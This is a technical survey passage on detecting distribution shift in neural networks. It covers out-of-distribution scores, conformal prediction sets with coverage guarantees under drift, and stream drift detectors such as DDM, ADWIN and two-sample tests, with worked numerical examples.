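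A network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, an example of the feature collapse described earlier. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To measure this overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave each an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. They regard the oracle's errors as irreducible for any score based on those features, though a more flexible classifier might separate the images somewhat better. The oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside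 ImageNet's 1,000.

The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, largely because it also includes feature directions in which OOD and familiar inputs don't differ. Suppose, for example, that OOD inputs differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in a single direction. The squared distance in that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 99 directions in which the two groups are alike reduces the AUROC to about 0.67, because random variation in those directions obscures the difference.

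Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to find the 32 to 256 most useful directions, then recalculated the Mahalanobis score from these alone. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the right directions depended on the OOD data. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting texture images and nature photographs from iNaturalist. An operator who does not know what kind of OOD data will arrive therefore cannot choose the directions in advance.

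Scores based on logits also had trouble separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is reasonably unsure which label to give. The scores separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

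Detection also failed on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs based on image captions. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, every detection score accepted at least 95% of the new ones, which is no better than chance. However, the new pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so the model may still label an undetected pair correctly.

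These experiments show that the scores cannot work in general, because a network may learn nothing that separates a new class from an old one. The scores may still work on some kinds of new input. How serious the problem is depends on how closely the inputs seen in deployment resemble the training classes.

### Outlier exposure, ensembles and scale

One popular remedy is outlier exposure, which adds OOD examples to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The loss is

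L = (cross-entropy on familiar inputs) + α × (cross-entropy with equal probabilities on outliers)

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with α set to 0.5 and outliers from another collection of everyday photographs. The network became better at detecting most of the new classes they tried, but not handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. It also became less accurate on its own classes. When the images came from other collections or were artificially distorted, accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. This is a poor tradeoff for an operator worried about drift, because the network has learned to assign low confidence to images it could have classified correctly.

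An explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. One way to choose better examples is to generate them with a language model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method called EOE that uses a language model's knowledge in place of real OOD data. This helps only with classes that the language model generates.

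Li and colleagues also object to detecting OOD inputs by epistemic uncertainty, as ensembles and Bayesian methods do. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data this uncertainty would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network. Their argument assumes that enough data would determine every weight, which was not true in the digit experiment of Izmailov and colleagues. But the undetermined weights in that experiment reduced accuracy, so the leftover uncertainty is not obviously useful.

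Larger networks with more pretraining are better detectors. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer pretrained on internet images. Even with that network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best ordinary score had a higher error. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD was drawn from that collection, so those networks had probably already seen the images that were meant to be unfamiliar.

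### Generative models that prefer foreign images

Unlike a classifier, a generative model can estimate P(x), the distribution of the inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flagging inputs with a low probability under such a model can fail completely. They trained Glow, which calculates an exact density for each image, and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode new images. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

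| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Items of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model therefore assigned a house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a CIFAR-10 test image, although it had not been trained on house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

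Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to how much the pixel values vary in each collection. Density can also mislead in a simpler case, where each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero input has the highest density, but it is nothing like the data, because nearly every draw lies about 55 units away from it. Checking whether an input's distance from zero is typical would flag the all-zero input. But Li and colleagues point out that it would pass another reasonable check, on whether the average of its numbers is typical.

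Their deeper objection is that the density of familiar data is the wrong quantity. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio P(x|OOD)/P(x), whose numerator is unknown. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below 0 flags larger values and has an AUROC of 0.92. The second model detects OOD inputs better despite fitting the familiar data worse, but nobody could know this without knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

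### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalized this difficulty. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available classifier as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. They proved that if all combinations are allowed, detection is not learnable with any nontrivial set of classifiers.

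The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Suppose one kind of input makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, and let α be the share of all inputs that are OOD. Rejecting this kind of input causes errors on a fraction 0.2(1 − α) of all inputs, and accepting it causes errors on a fraction 0.5α. Rejecting is therefore better only if α is above about 0.29. The training data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can make the right choice both above and below this threshold.

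Detection can remain impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for sets of classifiers that have a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and include classifiers that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by the same team, extends the impossibility results to AUROC. AUROC does not depend on α, the share of OOD inputs, so not knowing that share cannot fully explain why detection is impossible.

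The theorems rule out a detector that works in every case, but not one that works for a restricted set of cases. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images when the out-of-distribution images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both class and style. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, and several of the negative results became positive.

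### Progress on benchmarks

The practical reply to Li and colleagues is that detectors have done well on many test collections, but it is less clear whether those collections are good tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, some earlier researchers had tuned their methods on the test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* supplied separate images for tuning and compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. No method won on every dataset, though training with altered copies of images helped. All the methods had difficulty when the familiar test images included distorted pictures of known classes, which drift often produces and a good detector should accept.

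*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cleaned 11 older OOD datasets and found that the average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the measured error had come from the datasets. But on the paper's own benchmark, built from ImageNet's validation images, none of 21 detectors got below 64.4% with any network. EVA02-L, the network that did best on the other datasets, averaged 21.2% on them and 65.0% on this benchmark, even with the best detector for each dataset chosen after seeing the results. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or close to the best for every network.

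*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns that some near-OOD tests label a class as "OOD" although the network trained on it, so a good result may reflect this leak instead of the quality of the detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, and found that classification accuracy did not reliably indicate how well OOD detection would work. Researchers developed most detectors on everyday photographs, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) had to search for new settings on each benchmark from another field.

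### Predicting errors instead

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) questions the task of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection itself, because most papers on it state that their purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes but then test whether a score identifies foreign inputs. Suppose that a network distinguishes apes from bears and receives a photograph of an ape species missing from its training data. If it answers "ape", it is correct, and a detector has no mistake to catch. If it mistakes a familiar bear for an ape, a detector should catch the mistake, but the standard test rewards the detector for letting it through.

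They propose measuring the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among the answers the system accepts, averaged over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better. For example, a system might give four answers, one of them wrong, and accept them one by one from the most trusted to the least. If the wrong answer comes last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it comes first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, so a method cannot score well by making the network produce more mistakes that are easy to spot.

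Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on six image collections. The table shows AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera sites | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Lymph-node tissue, new hospital | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 network given other photographs | 20.8% | 18.5% |
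| New classes: house-number network given CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The Mahalanobis score beat softmax confidence only on new classes. No method consistently beat softmax across the realistic shifts, and the OOD scores beat it mainly when the new classes were very different from the old ones. An operator who expects new cameras or hospitals but no new classes so has little reason to prefer an OOD score to softmax confidence. However, this comparison covers only ranking, and softmax can rank right answers above wrong ones while being far too confident in both.

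The study also found a rounding error that may have made softmax look worse in other papers. A vision transformer's confidence is often so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so many inputs get the same score. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the confidence values. With 64-bit arithmetic, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Intensive-care records

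Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested detectors on intensive care records. The neural networks used data from a patient's first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. The paper compared detectors based on the uncertainty of single networks, Bayesian neural networks and ensembles with two simple models of the inputs themselves.

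One test multiplied a randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, as a faulty device or a change of units might. Most of the networks became worse at detecting the errors as the errors grew, although larger errors should be easier to detect. Their AUROC fell far below 0.5, meaning that they were more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. The theorem of Hein and colleagues would predict this for inputs far from the training data. The two models of the inputs did not have this problem. A simple check that each value lies within a plausible range would also have caught the largest errors.

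Ulmer and colleagues then removed groups of patients from the training data and tested whether the detectors recognised them later. The groups included emergency admissions, patients with epilepsy or kidney failure, and newborns. Every detector, including the two models of the inputs, failed on all groups except the newborns. A missed alarm does no harm if a network predicts deaths among epilepsy patients as accurately as among others, but if its predictions for them are worse, none of these detectors would have warned the staff.

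## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees

If a network's stated probabilities are unreliable, its operator can instead use a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such sets for any trained network, without retraining it or trusting its probabilities, by using a batch of labelled examples that the network did not train on. Drift can break the guarantee because new data may stop resembling that batch. Several methods repair the guarantee, each under its own assumptions.

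### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer chooses an error rate α and sets aside a calibration set of n labelled examples. The method then has three steps.

1. Score each calibration example by how badly the network did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label.
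2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input, work out the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and return every label that scores q or less.

Suppose α is 20%, the classes are cat, dog and horse, and nine calibration images have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Then k is 8 and q is 0.70, so the method returns every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives a new image 55% for cat, 33% for dog and 12% for horse, the set is {cat, dog}. If it gives cat 92%, the set is {cat}.

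The guarantee requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, so their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new image's true label then has a score that is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among the ten scores. In eight of those ranks it is no higher than 0.70, so the set contains the true label with probability 80%. In general, if no scores tie, the coverage, which is the probability that the set C(x) contains the true label y, satisfies

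1 − α ≤ P(y ∈ C(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine images, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 500 images and α at 10%, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad network, but the prediction sets may be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

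Under drift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose that a new camera makes the network give the true label less than 30% in two images out of five. Coverage falls to 60%, while q stays at 0.70. The sets do not necessarily get larger, because the method still builds them from the network's probabilities. If the network gives a wrong class 99%, the set contains only that class. (A test called a conformal martingale uses similar scores to check whether data are still exchangeable, and can serve as a drift alarm.)

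### What average coverage can hide

Even without drift, prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall while failing completely on one group. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) imagine a network that has memorised 90% of the cases it will receive and learned nothing about the rest. Sets that always cover the memorised cases and never cover the others reach the 90% target. If the unfamiliar cases then grow from 10% to 30% of the total, coverage falls to 70%, although nothing has changed within either group.

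Real failures are usually less extreme, but Angelopoulos and Bates say the simple score tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe another score that avoids this by adding up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the true label. In the example above, dog would score 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88.

A developer can also calibrate each group separately, which guarantees coverage within each group as long as old and new examples of that group are exchangeable. This requires defining the groups in advance and having enough labelled examples of each. Zhou and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage for every individual input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or trivially large sets.

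### Reweighting for covariate shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee when the inputs have changed but P(y|x) has not. They give each calibration example a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is high for inputs that have become more common. Each example's share of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new input x, is

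p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

The threshold is now the smallest calibration score at which the running total of these shares reaches 1 − α. Suppose the three highest-scoring calibration images were dim and the other six bright, and dim images then become three times as common relative to bright ones. Each dim image gets a weight of 3 and each bright one a weight of 1. For a new dim image, the total weight is 18, with 6 from the bright calibration images, 9 from the dim ones and 3 from the new image. Calibration images with scores up to 0.70 carry 12/18, or 67%, of the weight, and those with scores up to 0.90 carry 83%. The threshold therefore rises to 0.90, and the earlier set of cat and dog would also include horse.

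If the new input's own share of the total weight exceeds α, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the cutoff, and the method returns every label. This is reasonable when similar inputs were very rare in the old data. If such inputs could not have occurred in the old data, as with images from some new cameras, the density ratio is undefined and the guarantee does not apply.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. For numerical predictions like these, the score is the distance between the prediction and the true value, and the set is an interval around the prediction. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the test values. When the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true density ratio raised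 it to 90.8%.

The true ratio is unknown in practice, so the researchers estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This requires no labels. Weights from two kinds of classifier each gave 91.0% coverage. But each input had only five measurements, and the artificial shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers, logistic regression, assumes. A density ratio between two collections of photographs is much harder to estimate.

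Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². For the nine images above, this is 15²/33, or about 6.8. In the wing experiment, coverage varied more from split to split after weighting, by about the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size.

Similar weights based on class frequencies can correct for label shift. Neither kind of weight corrects for concept drift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because the ratio is then 1 everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

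### How much coverage drift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not require P(y|x) to stay fixed. Their weights depend on something that the developer knows in advance, such as the age of each example. For independent examples, they prove that

loss of coverage ≤ 2 Σ_i w_i d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th old example and the new one, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. Giving little weight to examples with a large d_i keeps the loss small. A more general version of the bound allows the examples to depend on each other.

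Under gradual drift, the natural choice is to multiply an example's weight by a constant ρ, slightly below 1, for each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, a 90% target gives at least 88% coverage. With ρ = 0.999, the method uses more old data, but the bound on the loss grows from 2 percentage points to 20. After a sudden change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 new examples and 5 after 300, so the guarantee is weak just after the change.

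The researchers tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, collected over two and a half years. They used full conformal prediction, a slower version that refits the model for every candidate answer, and set the target coverage at 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Recent errors weighted more | 89.0% | 0.606 |
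| Recent errors weighted more, in fitting the model too | 89.3% | 0.527 |

With the records shuffled to remove any drift, the ordinary method had 89.9% coverage, so the order of the data explains most of its shortfall. Weighting only the conformal scores widened the intervals, but also fitting the model mainly to recent data made them narrower than the ordinary method's. Conformal prediction can compensate for an outdated model with wider sets, but updating the model can make those sets more informative.

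An operator usually cannot calculate the bound on coverage loss, because the distances d_i are unknown. Barber and colleagues say that rough knowledge of the drift is likely to be enough for choosing weights. Setting all the weights to zero makes the bound zero, but the interval then contains every possible value.

### Adjusting the error rate after each outcome

The methods so far fix their weights or threshold from old data. Adaptive conformal inference also uses the outcomes of its own predictions. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate with a working rate α_t, which changes after each prediction:

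α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. If the working rate falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so the next prediction must be a hit. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty set, so the next must be a miss. The working rate can therefore never go more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. Since it moves up with each hit and down with each miss, this also limits how far the misses can depart from their target. After T predictions,

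|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting rate. If this is 10% and the step is 0.01, the right-hand side is 91/T, or 9.1 points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 points after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. They show four stocks for which a fixed error rate clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also simulated an election night with about 3,000 American counties reporting from east to west. With a fixed rate, coverage dropped sharply when reporting moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method kept it near 90%. In the stock predictions, the adaptive method's coverage swung much further from the target when they used a score that didn't divide the errors by the predicted volatility.

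Long-run average coverage guarantees little about any single prediction. A method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage but would be useless. Adaptive conformal inference can also return useless sets for a while. Starting from a working rate of 0.10 with a step of 0.01, twelve misses in a row take the rate to −0.008, and the next eight sets contain every possible answer. Average coverage can also be on target while coverage for one group of inputs is too low, as with split conformal prediction.

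The method also needs each label before the next prediction. A bank may learn only weeks later that a purchase was fraudulent, and Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels as an open problem. When labels arrive quickly, a working rate that stays far below the target means that the network's errors have become larger than those in the calibration data.

A larger step reacts faster to drift but makes the sets less stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied this instability when no drift occurs. With a constant step, every outcome moves the threshold, so it never settles. Strictly controlling the average miss rate makes some instability unavoidable. Over a million predictions, a method with exactly a 10% chance of a miss each time would typically have about 300 more or fewer misses than the expected 100,000. The bound above allows a difference of only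 91, so the adaptive method must sometimes enlarge or shrink sets that were already right.

Gui and colleagues found that if the permitted gap between average coverage and its target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, one algorithm can stay within this limit on any data and also do about as well as split conformal prediction when the data do not drift. Their algorithm follows split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count of misses would break the limit. If the permitted gap must shrink faster, coverage at individual steps becomes less accurate on stable data.

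### Shifts of unknown form

A developer who doesn't know what kind of shift has occurred can collect a small labelled sample of the new data and calibrate on that. This restores average coverage, but the prediction sets may still fail on inputs the network has never learned to handle. Zhou and colleagues therefore calibrate on half of the new sample and use the other half to train an audit model, which predicts whether the network's answer is right. The audit model can use the input itself, the network's confidence, the disagreement of an ensemble or an out-of-distribution score.

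Suppose the old network is 99% confident that a purchase is genuine, but the audit model estimates that such answers are now right only 60% of the time. The method replaces the probabilities with 60% for genuine and 40% for fraud, then applies split conformal prediction. If the threshold admits labels above 30%, the set contains both labels, so the bank knows to check the purchase. Average coverage holds no matter how poor the audit model is, provided that later cases come from the same distribution as the new sample. In the researchers' experiments, the method substantially improved coverage of difficult inputs. A second version is designed to reach the target coverage separately for inputs that the audit model classifies as reliable and for those it classifies as unreliable, but its guarantee weakens as the audit model misclassifies more inputs.

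Other recent methods are designed to use fewer new labels or none. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data to estimate how much coverage is lost after a shift and to recover part of it. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) presents a method for keeping coverage accurate for different kinds of input after a shift, and reports improvements on nine datasets, including sales, traffic and epidemic forecasts.

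*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets a limit on such savings by proving a lower bound on the number of new labels that useful sets for each class require when nothing is known about how the old and new distributions are related. Methods that assume some structure, such as a limit on how much the inputs of each class can change, may still work well when the assumption holds, but unlabelled data often cannot confirm that it does. In the earlier fraud example, the bank would need some recent purchases with known outcomes to find out that its sets no longer cover the right answer.

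## Detecting change in a stream of data

A drift detector monitors a network's errors, inputs or outputs over time and raises an alarm when their distribution appears to have changed. The bank in the fraud example could monitor its network's errors if it learned soon enough which purchases were fraudulent. An operator who gets labels late, or only for a few cases, has to monitor the inputs or outputs instead.

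### Watching the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004), compares the current error rate with the best one so far. After i cases, let p be the share of wrong answers and s its standard deviation:

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

The method stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3 s_min. After an alarm, it trains a new model on the cases that arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before reaching the alarm level, it treats the warning as false.

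Suppose the best error rate was 5% over 1,000 cases. Then s_min is 0.69 percentage points, so the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level is 7.1%. Because the rule adds s to the current error rate, an error rate of about 6.3% is enough to trigger the alarm.

However, p is an average over every case so far, so the more cases came before a change, the more slowly p responds to it. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the alarm comes about 100 cases later. If the same jump happens after 10,000 cases, the alarm comes about 300 cases later. A rise from 5% to 6% after 10,000 cases would take nearly 10,000 more to trigger an alarm.

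Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. In one of them, the right answer for every input reverses after 1,000 cases, which is pure concept drift. A neural network that kept learning from all the data ended with an error rate of 48.9%, while one that started over after each alarm ended with 1.9%. On a dataset with gradual drift, DDM reduced the error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%. DDM never raised an alarm on census records that all came from one point in time.

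ADWIN, from *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, instead of averaging over the whole past. As new values arrive, it checks whether the window can be cut into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, and the operator does not have to guess its length. In the example above, 100 cases after the jump to 20%, the average over the whole window is only 6.4%, but cutting the window at the jump gives averages of 5% before and 20% after.

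Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and how often it misses changes. Lowering its sensitivity setting, which ranges from 0 to 1, makes alarms rarer but missed changes more common.

Neither method detects harmful drift that leaves the error rate unchanged, as in the earlier scan example, where positive results became less reliable but accuracy did not change.

### Comparing two windows without labels

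Without labels, an operator can compare a window of old inputs with a window of new ones. For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value z, the test calculates the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below z, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of last year's patients were 50 or younger and 55% of this month's are, the gap is at least 0.15.

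Some gap will appear by chance even if nothing has changed. With n cases in each window, the gap will exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance 5% of the time, so this is the alarm threshold at the 5% level.

Testing many features makes false alarms almost certain. If an operator tests 100 independent features at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of features, so each test runs at the 0.05% level. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the features are related. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 cases per window, the gap needed for an alarm rises from about 0.06 to 0.09.

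Large windows cause a different problem, because the tests detect real changes that are too small to matter. At the 5% level, the gap needed for an alarm is about 0.06 with 1,000 cases per window but only 0.006 with 100,000. If patients' ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 years, a gap of 0.06 corresponds to a change of three years in their average age, and a gap of 0.006 to a change of less than four months. Few networks would become noticeably less accurate after such a small change. The Bonferroni correction does little to prevent these alarms, since the change is real. An operator with a lot of data therefore does better to decide how large a gap matters and ignore smaller ones, even if they are statistically significant.

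Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. Its similarity function equals 1 for two identical inputs and approaches 0 as inputs become more different. The statistic is the average similarity within the old window, plus the average within the new window, minus twice the average between an old input and a new one. If all three averages are 0.6, the statistic is 0. If the average between old and new inputs is 0.4 and the other two are still 0.6, the statistic is 0.4. To find out whether chance could explain the result, the operator mixes the two windows, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the statistic for each split.

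MMD can detect that height and weight are no longer correlated even if each has the same distribution as before. Testing each feature separately would miss this change. But MMD compares every pair of inputs, so ten times as much data takes a hundred times as much computation.

### Testing the classifier's outputs

The network can also reduce each input to a few numbers before the test. Lipton and colleagues showed that, under label shift, a change in class frequencies must change how often the network gives each answer if its confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix lists how often the network gives each answer for each true class. With two classes, such as ill and healthy patients, the network only has to flag ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

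In the scan example, the network flags 18% of patients when 10% are ill and 11.6% when 2% are ill. With 1,000 patients in each window, this difference is about four times its standard error. Counting the flagged patients therefore reveals a change that accuracy does not, and it requires no labels.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether this approach also works for other kinds of shift. They altered test sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 objects by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, making adversarial changes, or removing images from one class. They varied the strength of the alteration and the share of images affected. Each method tested for a difference at the 5% level, with a Bonferroni correction where it ran several tests. The table shows the share of these shifts that some of the methods detected, by number of new images.

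| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each pixel value | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each softmax output | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Frequencies of the network's answers | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD, pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD, features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

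Testing the softmax outputs was the best method overall, although many of the shifts were not label shift. One likely reason is that it needs a correction for only ten tests, while testing each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image would need one for 3,072. The softmax outputs also show changes that the answers alone don't, such as when blur lowers a network's confidence from 95% to 80% without changing its answer. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly on small samples because it has to learn the difference from half of the images and test it on the other half.

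The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between shifts. The test on softmax outputs needed just 50 images to detect the strongest rotations and enlargements 70% of the time. But when the researchers removed images from one class, the same test detected the change only 7% of the time with 200 images, and needed 10,000 to reach 70%. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect in small samples.

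The tests also detected harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues used a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable, with views from one half of the turn as old data and views from the other half as new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. The tests even detected a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, which people would hardly notice.

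Tests on a model's outputs cannot detect a change that does not affect those outputs. The outputs may stay the same because of feature collapse or because, as in the fraud example, only the correct answers have changed.

### Using uncertainty in place of errors

ADWIN accepts any stream of numbers, so an operator without labels can give it the network's uncertainty instead of its errors. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) calls this Uncertainty Drift Detection. For each input, the network makes 50 or 100 predictions with dropout switched on. The method feeds ADWIN the entropy of the averaged probabilities or, for numerical predictions, the variance between the predictions. When ADWIN raises an alarm, the operator obtains labels for the most recent cases, equal to 1% of the stream, and retrains the network on these and the original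 training data.

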